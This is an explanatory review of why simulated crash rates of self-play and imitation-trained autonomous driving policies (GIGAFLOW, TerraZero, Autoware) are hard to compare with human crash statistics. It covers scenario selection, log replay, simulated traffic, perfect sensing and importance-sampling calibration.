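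These 200 scenarios are the "hardest" only in the sense that they have the most crossing paths. If they come from the same 10,000 scenarios as the main test, they make up 2% of it. The policy trained with 30 minutes of human data has an at-fault collision rate of 2.6% in them, so they would account for only about 7% of its at-fault collisions. Removing them would lower its overall at-fault rate from 0.7% to about 0.66%, while a test in which half the scenarios were like these would raise it to about 1.6%.

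Another benchmark, InterPlan, makes recorded nuPlan scenes harder by adding hazards such as construction zones, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians. The TerraZero policy from Wu and colleagues scores 94.19 on the standard nuPlan test but only about 71 on InterPlan. Most of the drop comes from slower progress. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions falls from 99.0 to 95.5 out of 100, so the shortfall from a perfect score grows from about 1 point to 4.5.

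In the same paper, the best setting for one planner depends on the choice of scenes. SPDM is a rule-based planner that compares a number of candidate paths at each step. Increasing the number of candidates from 15 to 60 slightly lowers its score on the standard test, from 92.28 to 91.60, but raises its score on InterPlan from 42.00 to 63.66. These scores are not crash rates, but a developer who looked only at the standard test would choose the setting that performs much worse in unusual situations.

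Converting any of these results into an ordinary crash rate would require knowing how common each type of scene is in everyday driving. If interactive scenes make up 5% of real driving and 50% of a test, their results should get a tenth of the weight they have in the test. Traffic statistics do not show how many of the miles driven nationally involve an unprotected turn or a merge, so the weights would have to come from a large random sample of recorded driving.

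### Recordings that ended safely

Recorded scenes also bias the comparison in the policy's favour, because the human drives almost never include a collision. Nearly every scenario starts from a situation that a person got through safely, among road users whose actual movements left room to avoid a crash.

The recordings cover only a small fraction of the average distance between police-reported crashes, so they would contain almost no crashes even if none had been removed. The human figure, however, counts only drives that ended in a crash, such as those in which another driver ran a red light at high speed. A test built from these recordings has almost no such situations, and running more policies through it does not add any.

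Leaving any hazard out of a test matters more when the policy is better. This omission makes no practical difference for a policy that has an at-fault collision about every 8 km, but it could hide most of the crashes of a policy that appears to drive millions of kilometres without one. Recordings can therefore show that a policy is much worse than human drivers, but they are much less useful for showing that it is better.

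The safe starting positions also favour the policy, especially since an expert driver drove the recording vehicles, according to Cornelisse and colleagues (2026). The national average includes drivers who arrive at a junction too fast.

The time limit has the opposite effect. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) found that vehicles with distant goals tried to squeeze past others and through narrow lanes to arrive within nine seconds, which led to more collisions. A human driver could arrive late instead. They do not report how many collisions the deadline caused, so it is unclear whether this effect outweighs the advantage of the safe start.

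### How many roads are enough?

The national human figure covers every kind of public road, while a policy is usually tested on the kinds of road it trained on. Whether its collision rate holds on other roads depends on how well its driving generalizes, which depends heavily on the number of training scenes.

Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) trained policies on between 10 and 50,000 scenarios, keeping the human driving data and the reward the same. In the main test, the at-fault collision rate of the policy with 30 minutes of human data fell from 14% with 10 scenarios to 0.7% with 50,000. The next table gives the at-fault rates in the 200 interactive scenarios.

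| Training scenarios | Self-play only | Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Most of the improvement came before 10,000 scenarios, and increasing the number to 50,000 made no clear difference in these harder scenes. Each scenario has its own starting positions, goals and piece of road, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the variety of roads alone. A possible explanation in the paper for the lack of further improvement is that the training scenes are small and have few interactions, so the policies rarely get to practise difficult coordination, and more scenes of the same type would not change that.

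Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit. With 10,000 or more training scenarios, the policy did about as well in new scenes as in its training scenes, but the new scenes came from the same dataset and so had the same mix of common and rare road layouts. They also examined the worst 0.5% of scenes for each type of failure. Vehicles left the road most often at unusual layouts, including roundabouts, tight corners, narrow lane entries and parking lots, and large vehicles had the most trouble. Collisions were concentrated at junctions, on fast highways and in crowded scenes. Roundabouts accounted for 15% of one group of worst scenes.

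A region's collision rate would therefore depend on how many roundabouts and narrow entries its roads have. A collision percentage averaged over Waymo's scenes would understate the rate in a town with many of them and overstate it in one with wide, straight streets.

The researchers also tested an unfamiliar task on familiar roads. Fewer than 2% of the vehicles in the training data had to reverse or make a U-turn. In 13 scenes from the test set, they moved the vehicles' goals behind them. The share of vehicles that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the collision rate rose from zero to 10%. After 15 minutes of extra training on these 13 scenes, every vehicle reached its goal. This shows that the policy can learn a known manoeuvre quickly, but gives little evidence of how it would handle another unfamiliar one.

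GIGAFLOW had far fewer roads and far more driving on them. Its eight maps each have between 4 and 40 km of lanes, and training covered 1.6 billion km, enough to drive every kilometre of lane nearly 12 million times. Even counting all 128 variants as separate maps, that is about 700,000 times per kilometre. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report a separate long test on maps not used in training. If the long test used the training maps, its 3 million km show how reliably the policy drives on roads where it has trained extensively.

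People also do much of their driving on familiar routes, so some familiarity is fair, but no person has driven the same street hundreds of thousands of times. This difference favours the policy by an unknown amount. The policy also drove successfully in nuPlan and Waymax, on real road layouts it had not trained on and, in nuPlan, on both sides of the road. It evidently did not just memorize eight maps, but those tests are much too short to show whether it can go millions of kilometres between incidents on new roads.

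In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested transfer between cities more systematically. They trained five TerraZero policies, each on a different set of maps, which were Waymo's maps, five synthetic CARLA towns, all the nuPlan cities, the American nuPlan cities, and Las Vegas alone. They tested every policy on Waymo's scenes and in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The safety score runs from 0 to 1 and is the lowest of four partial scores, which cover at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping enough time to avoid a collision.

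The choice of training maps made little difference to the scores. The policies' averages over the five test locations ranged from 0.722, for the one trained on synthetic towns, to 0.740. The policies averaged 0.833 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, although four of the five had trained only on maps with right-hand traffic.

The choice of test city mattered much more. The average was 0.544 in Las Vegas and 0.82 to 0.83 in the other nuPlan cities, and even the policy trained only in Las Vegas did poorly there. Human crash rates also vary by city. Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in 8.4 times as many fatal crashes per mile as those in Boston. A policy tested in an easy city could therefore look safer than human drivers in a difficult one even if it drives no better than they do.

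The transfer results are encouraging but too coarse to support a claim about crash rates. Each combination of policy and city has about 100 scenarios. If we treat each scenario as a pass or a fail, a score of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.08. At 50 m per scenario, each policy drives only 5 km in each city. A test that short would almost certainly miss a type of junction that caused one extra crash every 10,000 km, but those crashes would give the policy a crash rate more than 80 times the national human figure.

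## Do simulated road users and perfect sensing make crashes rarer?

Simulated road users and perfect sensing very probably make crashes rarer in GIGAFLOW's long test. Every other vehicle in that test is a cautious copy of the policy, and the policy receives the positions and speeds of up to 40 neighbours, even those that would be hidden from view. Tests with recorded or rule-based traffic often make crashes more common, because some of that traffic drives into cars that a person would have avoided. Few experiments have measured the size of either effect.

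### It takes two to avoid a crash

When one driver runs a red light, a crash follows only if nobody else stops or swerves in time. A driver's crash rate therefore depends partly on how careful everyone else is. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* shows how strong this dependence can be. In the Tartu training run, vehicles whose collision-penalty weight was in the lowest tenth of the range lost little reward by crashing. The table sorts vehicle pairs by how many of these reckless drivers they contain. It assumes that the 49% of collisions that involved a reckless driver include the 8% that involved two.

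| Reckless drivers in the pair | Share of all pairs | Share of collisions | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 51% | 1 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 3.6 |
| Two | 1% | 8% | 13 |

One reckless driver multiplies the risk by 3.6, and a second multiplies it by about 3.6 again. The risk behaves roughly like a product,

risk = k · c₁ · c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ stand for the carelessness of the two drivers and k is a constant.

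If real traffic followed the same formula, driving among careful copies of itself would make a policy look much safer than it would be among human drivers. GIGAFLOW's 3 million km between incidents, taken at face value, is 3.6 times the national figure of 829,000 km per police-reported crash. Among copies, the policy's carelessness enters the product twice, so that carelessness would be 1/√3.6, or about 53%, of the human average. A single GIGAFLOW car among human drivers would then have 53% of their crash rate and would go about 1.6 million km between crashes instead of 3 million.

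This calculation is only an illustration. Road departures and single-vehicle crashes involve no second driver, and three groups of vehicles from another policy's training are weak evidence for a general law. The calculation also assumes that people would predict the policy's movements as well as its copies do. If people predicted them less well, the policy might crash more often than the people around it.

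### The same policy in different company

Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) tested each of their policies among copies of itself and in log replay. Their imitation policy is SMART, a model that predicts the next short movement of every vehicle in a scene. The table gives the rates for collisions of all kinds.

| Training | Among copies | In log replay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% |
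| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Imitation of 30 minutes | 9.5% | 17.9% |
| Imitation of 30 hours | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Imitation of the full Waymo dataset | 6.1% | 4.4% |

The policy trained with 30 minutes of human data collided ten times as often in log replay as among copies of itself. Part of that gap comes from replayed cars hitting it from behind. But its at-fault rate in log replay, 0.7%, is more than three times its rate for all collisions among copies. With 30 hours of human data, collisions among copies almost disappeared, so that test could no longer show how the policy drives among road users that aren't copies of it.

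SMART shows the opposite pattern, but only with enough data. When trained on 30 minutes of recordings, it collided more often in log replay than when it controlled every car, and the order reversed only at 30 hours. A plausible explanation is that a well-trained imitator stays close to the recorded driver's collision-free path. When SMART controls every car, they all drift from their recorded paths at once, which creates traffic that was absent from its training data.

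The paper's text compares the 6% among copies with 1.6% in log replay, which makes this contrast look larger because the 1.6% counts only at-fault collisions. SMART's off-road rates are 53.5% among copies and 1.1% in log replay. This gap is so wide that the two tests may not score the same kinds of vehicles, which is another reason for caution.

Another experiment separates the effect of training partners from that of imitation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies only against recorded traffic. These policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in log replay but 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves. Like the self-play policies, they did best in the kind of traffic they had trained with. GIGAFLOW's long test also uses familiar traffic, although it is more careful than the training traffic was.

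In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, traffic that could brake did not consistently cause fewer collisions than recorded traffic.

| Training | Collisions with IDM traffic | Collisions in log replay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 5.2% | 4.2% |

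Most of these differences are small, given the stated margins of about half a percentage point. An IDM car cannot steer away from a vehicle approaching from the side, and it stays in the lane centre where the recorded driver may have moved over to make room.

The self-play tests also make collisions rarer by removing vehicles that reach their goals. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPACER* that this gradually empties the road and makes the scene easier. In log replay, the recorded cars stay on the road.

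### Cars that cannot brake

Log replay can create collisions. Suppose two cars travel at 36 km/h with a gap of 12 m, and the policy controls the one in front. It brakes at 4 m/s² for a pedestrian whom the recorded driver had passed without slowing. The replayed car behind keeps its speed and hits the policy's car 2.4 seconds later, at a closing speed of 35 km/h. A human driver in the rear car who took one second to react and then braked equally hard would have stopped 2 m behind the policy's car.

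The at-fault rule excuses the policy in this case, but not in every case where a person would have reacted. A replayed car may cut in just ahead of the policy's car, into a gap that the human driver had left but the policy has not. Cornelisse and colleagues note that some of these manoeuvres make a collision almost physically impossible to avoid, yet it can still count as at-fault.

The further a policy departs from the recorded drive, the more often it can collide with recorded traffic, which can't react to it. The policy trained by self-play alone was on average 13.3 m ahead of or behind the human's position along the route, mostly because it drove faster. With human data added to the training, the average gap was 5.6 m. A car 13 m ahead of the human's position can enter a junction while the recorded cross traffic is still passing through. Real drivers would have seen the car coming and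 might have slowed down.

Log replay also leaves out collisions caused by human reactions. A real driver startled by an odd manoeuvre may brake too hard or swerve into the next lane, but a replayed driver just repeats the recorded motion. The missing reactions therefore both add and remove simulated collisions, though they probably add more than they remove.

### Who gives way in Tartu?

The University of Tartu researchers staged 63 encounters between two cars at junctions and roundabouts on the map of their city. One car approached on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line, which on this map means it must give way. Both cars were driven by copies of the policy and would have collided if neither had changed speed.

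There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy had evidently learned a way of settling who goes first that had almost nothing to do with priority.

This result follows from the training, which penalized the policy for collisions but not for crossing a stop line. Two cars can avoid colliding by following any shared convention, and these cars share one because they run the same network. In the same way, driving on the left is no more dangerous than driving on the right if everyone does it. The danger arises when a car follows a different convention from the drivers around it, for example by failing to wait on a side road in Tartu when a person on the main road expects it to.

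The staged meetings do not show whether the policy would stop in time if the car on the main road did not slow down. Its drives on CARLA's routes, where it met rule-based vehicles instead of copies of itself, give some reason to doubt that it would. It collided with other vehicles 15 times, including twice when it failed to give way at a four-way stop and three times while overtaking in the oncoming lane. It also got stuck in 17% of the drives. Sometimes it pulled out to pass while another vehicle was approaching, both braked, and neither made room. The Tartu paper lists relying "too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles" among the policy's faults.

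The policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenes where a person was waiting at a crosswalk. The researchers then made the person walk across on a fixed path.

| What the policy did | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
| Drove across behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Drove across in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

The paper counts the first two rows as yielding, which gives 85%. But passing close behind pedestrians is safe only if they keep walking, and real pedestrians, unlike the simulated ones, may stop or step back when they see a car coming.

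The policy's habit of using the oncoming lane to drive around stop lines at red lights was also less dangerous in training than it would be on a street. The simulator disabled all the lights in half the episodes and otherwise changed each light at random, so a green light never guaranteed that the way was clear. Traffic trained under those conditions has to watch for cars from every direction, while human drivers with a green light look less carefully because they expect others to stop.

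A collision count leaves out unsafe driving that doesn't end in contact. In simulation, a policy can take another car's right of way thousands of times without a collision if that car always brakes. Among human drivers, its crash rate would depend on how often those drivers were distracted.

### How human is the simulated traffic?

The most common measure of realism in this field is the score from Waymo's simulation challenge, which ranges from 0 to 1. A model simulates each scene many times, and the score measures how closely the simulations match the recorded movements, based on how probable the recorded values of features such as speed and distance to other vehicles are among the simulated ones. The table shows results that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list under the 2023 version of the score.

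| Traffic | Overall realism | Speed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every road user stands still | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GIGAFLOW policy | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Recorded human driving | 0.72 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Simulated cars that never move score more than two-thirds as high as real human driving, so GIGAFLOW's 0.62 is less impressive than it sounds. Its traffic rarely collides, as is true of human traffic, but it does no better on the collision measure than stationary cars. Its speeds also match human speeds poorly.

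Chang and colleagues describe two further problems with the score. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park while their policy continued along the road, and the policy scored worse even though its choice was normal. Sensor errors in the recordings can also create false collisions, and simulated traffic that repeats them then scores better.

Their method rewards a self-play policy for movements that an imitation model considers likely. On a later version of the realism score, it reached 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play. The best imitation model in their comparison scored 0.766 but had a collision rate of 6%, whereas people almost never collide in a scene of eight or nine seconds. The traffic rated most realistic therefore crashes far more often than people do, so the score cannot show whether a policy has faced realistic danger.

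To study how the choice of traffic affects the evaluation of other driving programs, Chang and colleagues also ran 38 of them in recorded traffic (log replay), in traffic from an imitation model and in their own simulated traffic. Scores in their own traffic agreed least with scores in log replay, which they interpret as a sign that their traffic reacts more realistically. That is possible, but traffic that reacted unnaturally would also lower the agreement. Without results from human traffic, the correlations cannot show which simulation is right.

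### What perfect sensing leaves out

Human drivers and sensors both miss things. The next table lists several causes of real crashes and how GIGAFLOW's training treats each.

| Cause | GIGAFLOW's training |
|---|---|
| Missed road users | The policy receives only the nearest 20 within 200 m, and up to 5% of vehicles at times receive none |
| A blocked view | Not modelled explicitly |
| Errors in measurements or maps | Noise in the vehicle's own state, and random removal of 40% to 50% of the map points |
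| Delay | A decision every 0.3 seconds, and braking force that takes time to build up |
| Unusual steering or acceleration | The response varies by up to about 25%, but the policy knows the values for its own vehicle |
| Mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre | Not among the hazards that the paper describes |

The long test was easier in several of these respects. The policy made decisions more often, its motion had no random noise, and it received information about up to 40 of the 49 other vehicles. At 50 km/h, a car moves 4.2 m between decisions in training but 0.9 m in the long test. The Apple team found that the crash rate depends on how often the policy makes decisions, so a real system that took longer to process its sensor data might not match the simulated rate.

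The Tartu researchers' results suggest that hardware differences matter too. They varied steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including these changes in the policy's inputs, and also varied tyre grip. Without the variation in steering and acceleration, their policies made no meaningful progress even in another simulator, CARLA, because its vehicles respond differently and the policies steered too much or too little. The researchers still assume perfect observation of the road and other vehicles, and write that they will have to add hidden objects and detection errors before their policy can work in a real car.

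GIGAFLOW's policy has been tested on imperfect data in Waymax and nuPlan, whose scenes come from recorded sensor data with missing objects, wrong traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. The policy did well in these tests, although perception problems contributed to some of its few at-fault collisions. The tests are too short to show how often such problems would cause a crash.

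### Driving from camera images

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* addresses part of the sensing problem in three steps. A small network first learns to drive by self-play with full information about its surroundings. It then teaches a larger network that receives only rendered images, in which vehicles are plain boxes and one box can hide another. During this training, the larger network controls all the vehicles, and the small network supplies the path it would have taken from each position. The researchers then retrain only the part of the larger network that processes images, using pairs of real photographs and rendered versions of the same scenes.

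The last step shows that good planning is of little use when image processing is poor. One version of the network scored 33.2 out of 100 on HUGSIM, the benchmark with photorealistic images. When the researchers removed the part of the training that makes the network represent a photograph and its rendered counterpart in the same way, the score fell to 18.5, even though the path planner was identical. The HUGSIM score combines several qualities, so we can't tell from it how many collisions poor vision added.

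The paper also reports results on another benchmark, NAVSIM, including a score out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The table compares self-play with imitation for two versions of the network, both driving from camera images.

| Version and starting position | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among 64 paths, recorded start | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Chooses among 64 paths, displaced start | 90.2 | 93.7 |
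| Predicts one path, recorded start | 96.1 | 90.2 |
| Predicts one path, displaced start | 79.0 | 80.4 |

Self-play improved results in three of the four comparisons and made them considerably worse in the other. In HUGSIM, its collisions were also slower, averaging 7 km/h compared with 19 km/h for imitation. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of imperfect sensing, because the imitation policy also used cameras. The rendered world also lacks debris, unusual obstacles, weather and changes in light. The teacher may react to a hidden object that its student cannot see.

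### Is some simulated traffic harder than reality?

Much of the traffic in simulated tests arguably drives worse than people do. More than half of GIGAFLOW's Waymax collisions involved IDM cars that behaved badly, for example by swerving into the tested car. In CARLA, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 20% of their policy's infractions to pedestrians and cyclists who rushed into the road and ignored its attempts to avoid them. HUGSIM's hardest level has cars that try to cause a collision. At that level, the imitation policy outscored the self-play policy, 32.5 to 21.6, partly because it drove fast enough to escape, while the self-play policy gave way and often got stuck.

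The reply is a good reason not to treat raw collision rates from Waymax or CARLA as the rates at which policies would crash among human road users. It does not support the 3 million km figure, because the long test had none of this traffic. In that test, nearly all the known differences from real driving, both in the other road users and in sensing, favour the policy.

An experiment could measure much of the effect with little new work, because GIGAFLOW already has settings for vehicles that put little weight on collisions, fail to see others or brake without reason. The Apple team could repeat the long test with a stated share of each kind and report the tested policy's incidents separately. If making 5% of the other drivers inattentive cut the distance between incidents from 3 million km to 300,000 km, the other drivers' carefulness would account for most of the original result. The team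 could then add missed detections and delays, one at a time, at the rates engineers measure in a real vehicle, to find how much each changes the incident rate.

Human behaviour is harder to add to a simulation. Although volunteers in linked driving simulators could control the other cars, they would never drive the millions of kilometres needed to measure a crash rate. But they could repeat Tartu's 63 junction encounters from the main road, while the researchers counted how often the policy pulled out in front of them and measured how hard they had to brake.

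## Can a simulator be calibrated to give a comparable crash rate?

Calibration can make a simulator's crash rate only partly comparable with human crash statistics. Researchers at the University of Michigan have tuned simulated human drivers until they crash about as often as real drivers in Michigan, and in similar ways. A policy placed in this traffic can be compared with the simulated drivers around it on the same roads and with the same definition of a crash. But the policy's crash rate also depends on how those drivers behave in the last seconds before a crash, and a realistic overall crash rate is weak evidence that this behaviour is realistic.

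### Simulated drivers who stop paying attention

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The first step is to fit a traffic model to recordings of ordinary driving, so that the simulated vehicles choose each action about as often as real drivers do in the same situations. The recordings contain hardly any crashes, so with this model alone the simulated vehicles may crash far too often or far too rarely.

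The researchers therefore add human error. They cite a US study of crash causes that attributes 41% of crashes to failures to recognize a hazard, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. To model this error, they give every vehicle a small probability at each time step of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. A driver who ignores the car ahead may run into it, and one who ignores a car in the next lane may cut it off.

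In the simulator described in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), each hazard has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver might have some probability of causing a rear-end crash when the car ahead is less than 20 m away and at least 5 m/s slower.

The researchers then tune the error probabilities to match real crash statistics. Let Aₖᵢ be the rate of crash type k that error i causes at its starting probability, and Iᵢ the factor by which they change that probability. The expected rate of crash type k is

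Rₖ = Aₖ₁I₁ + Aₖ₂I₂ + … + AₖₙIₙ.

An optimization program chooses a factor between 0.5 and 2 to scale how often each driving error occurs, so that the simulated crash rates come as close as possible to the real ones. In an invented example, with all rates per million miles, ignoring the car ahead causes 0.8 rear-end crashes, and ignoring a car alongside causes 0.2 rear-end crashes and 1.0 sideswipes. The real rates are 1.35 rear-end crashes and 0.75 sideswipes. Matching the sideswipes requires the factor for the second error, I₂, to be 0.75. Matching the rear-end crashes then requires 0.8 × I₁ + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.35, so the factor for the first error, I₁, is 1.5.

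This calculation assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only for small changes, so they rerun the simulation after each adjustment and tune again.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that the tuned simulated traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations also resembles Ann Arbor's. The researchers adjusted the error rates to get this match, so it shows that the tuning worked but does not independently test the model.

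### Making rare crashes frequent

At three crashes per million miles, a competent policy would have to drive very far in this traffic before it had enough crashes to measure its crash rate. The Michigan researchers shorten the test by importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the measured rate for the change.

Let x stand for everything the surrounding traffic does in one episode. P(x) is the probability of x in natural traffic, q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, and P(A|x) the probability that the policy crashes when x happens. The natural crash rate per episode is a sum over all possible x:

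P(A) = Σ P(A|x) · P(x) = Σ P(A|x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · q(x).

The second form is an average over the altered traffic in which each crash has the weight W(x) = P(x) / q(x). After n episodes in the altered traffic, the estimate is

P(A) ≈ (W₁c₁ + W₂c₂ + … + Wₙcₙ) / n,

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. For this to work, every situation in which the policy could crash naturally must also be possible in the altered traffic.

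Suppose a dangerous cut-in naturally happens in one episode in a million, and the altered traffic includes it in one in a hundred. Each episode with a cut-in then gets a weight of 0.000001 / 0.01, or 0.0001. If the policy has five crashes in 10,000 episodes, all after such cut-ins, the estimated natural rate is 5 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or 5 crashes per 100 million episodes. As a check, the test would contain about 100 cut-ins, so the policy crashed in about 5% of them, and 5% of one in a million is 5 in 100 million. It would take about 100 million episodes of natural traffic to produce five such crashes.

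At every step, the Michigan system scores each nearby vehicle by multiplying the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, then adding up the results. The vehicle with the highest score then makes dangerous manoeuvres more often than it naturally would, while the others behave naturally. In Part I, the formula for the altered probabilities contains a factor of 3,000, which would make them add up to far more than 1. The accompanying text, however, describes a weighted average of natural and dangerous behaviour, which would be valid.

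An earlier paper, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied the idea to simulated motorways. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) then used reinforcement learning to teach the surrounding vehicles which dangerous manoeuvres to make and when. Most moments in traffic carry no risk, and the network can learn nothing about crashes from them, so the researchers trained it only on the critical ones. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

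The table shows the number of tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%. The last two rows are for a real car on a test track among simulated vehicles, and the natural-traffic figures in those rows are calculated.

| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 |
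| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 |

For the two-lane motorway, the researchers also ran 234 million episodes of natural traffic as a check. The tested driving model crashed in 0.32% of episodes in the altered traffic, about 20,000 times its natural rate. After weighting, the two rates agreed. But at the natural rate, the natural-traffic run would contain only about 37 crashes, so the check could miss an error of up to about a third.

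Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that the estimates have the same expected value as tests in the natural traffic model. Importance sampling produces these estimates faster, but it does not correct any error caused by differences between that model and real traffic.

### A thousand times the human rate

Part II of the 2026 study applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the university's Mcity test track. The track has an urban main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The method treats the driver as a black box, so it could also test a policy trained by self-play.

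Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated from about 3,500 laps that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, or once every 535 km. They compared this with Michigan's 3.00 crashes per million miles and concluded that Autoware crashes about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same rate, so the 2026 figure is not a new measurement.

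Even this comparison has mismatches. The Michigan figure appears to count each crash once, however many vehicles were involved, while Autoware's is a rate per vehicle. Adjusting for the national average of 1.77 vehicles per crash reduces the factor of 1,000 to about 570. The state's rate also covers motorways and country roads, while the test covers urban streets with a 30 mph limit, where people probably crash more often per mile. If the state's records leave out unreported crashes, simulated drivers tuned to match them will have too few minor collisions.

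None of this changes the result for Autoware, whose crash rate is hundreds of times too high under any interpretation. But for a policy with a crash rate close to the human one, a factor of two could change which driver looks safer.

Even a statistically unbiased method gives a crash rate for a driver in a particular simulated environment, so the absolute rate also depends on the test. In 2023, the real car on the urban track ran an earlier version of Autoware. Estimating a crash rate in natural traffic to within 30% takes about 30 crashes, so the 21 million tests in the table imply roughly one crash per 700,000 tests. Even if each test had covered only a tenth of a mile, that would be one crash per 70,000 miles, about 200 times the distance per crash in the 2026 study. The software, the route and the traffic model may all have contributed to the difference.

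The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, so the test left out perception errors. They name the realism of sensor data and human behaviour as the two main gaps between their simulation and real driving.

### Why the rarest actions set the crash rate

Two traffic models can both reproduce ordinary driving well and still have very different crash rates. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, a 2023 paper that the Michigan work builds on, describes a neural network trained to imitate recorded traffic. The network reproduced normal driving, but its simulated vehicles crashed unrealistically often because the training data contained so few dangerous moments. The researchers added a filter that lets a vehicle carry out a dangerous manoeuvre only with a set probability, which brings the crash rate down to a realistic level.

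Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, object that such filters change the model's own crash rate by several orders of magnitude. They wanted realistic crashes to follow directly from the model of driving. In their model, a neural network predicts the average and the standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. The simulator then adds a random deviation:

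acceleration = predicted average + predicted standard deviation × random number.

Researchers often draw the random number from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues use a distribution with a much heavier tail. The probability of a deviation larger than s standard deviations is

(1 + s/a)^(1/k),

where a is positive, k is negative, and both come from recorded driving. For acceleration along the road at one German motorway site, they found a = 2.21 and k = −0.223. By this formula, about one deviation in 200 exceeds five standard deviations, compared with one in 1.7 million under the bell curve. At five steps per second, that means once every 40 seconds instead of once every four days of driving.

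In simulated motorway traffic, the Gaussian drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. At the human rate the paper uses, about two crashes per million miles, they would have had around 70. The drivers with the heavier tail had 3.1 crashes per million miles. The average behaviour was the same in both runs, so the difference came entirely from the random deviations.

This is good evidence that the tail of the distribution determines the crash rate. There is much weaker evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that the heavy-tailed model reproduces the human rate. The reported test statistic implies that the run covered only about 1.3 million miles and had about four crashes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The traffic also came from German motorways, while the human rate is NHTSA's American one.

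The network may also have contributed to the Gaussian model's failure. At another site, large sideways deviations were about 186,000 times as frequent as the bell curve predicts, which implies that at least 5% exceeded five predicted standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution has more than 4% of its values over five standard deviations from its mean. The network's predicted mean or standard deviation must therefore have been wrong at that site, so the bell curve's shape was not the only source of error.

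### What a matching total leaves open

A simulator that matches the real human crash rate can still give the wrong crash rate for a learned policy. For example, two simulators might both match the human rate, with every crash involving two cars. In the first, one driver's lapse causes the crash and the other driver can do nothing to avoid it. In the second, a crash happens only when both drivers lapse at once. A policy that never lapses but otherwise drives like the people around it would have half the human crash rate in the first simulator, because others would still hit it, and would never crash in the second.

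The tuning assumption fails in the same example. Doubling every driver's lapses doubles the crashes in the first simulator, where one driver's lapse is enough to cause a crash, but quadruples them in the second, where both drivers must lapse. Repeated tuning can still match the real total, but it does not show how many real crashes an alert second driver could have prevented. Matching the mix of crash types narrows the possibilities, though some types, such as rear-end crashes, can result from one driver's lapse or from both.

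Comparing behaviour just before impact would be a more direct check. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors for Autonomous Vehicle*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared reconstructed real crashes with crashes from two programs that generate dangerous scenarios. Real drivers braked harder and harder as the impact approached, whereas the other vehicles in the generated crashes mostly kept accelerating towards the tested car.

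A policy that fails an adversarial test may have failed against attackers instead of careless people. CrashSim finds a similar real crash for each traffic scene and uses it to guide the timing of the simulated drivers' reactions, which makes their braking more realistic. Its developers used it to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. Testing policies on these scenarios can show which one handles danger best, but it can't give a crash rate per mile without knowing how often each scenario occurs in real driving.

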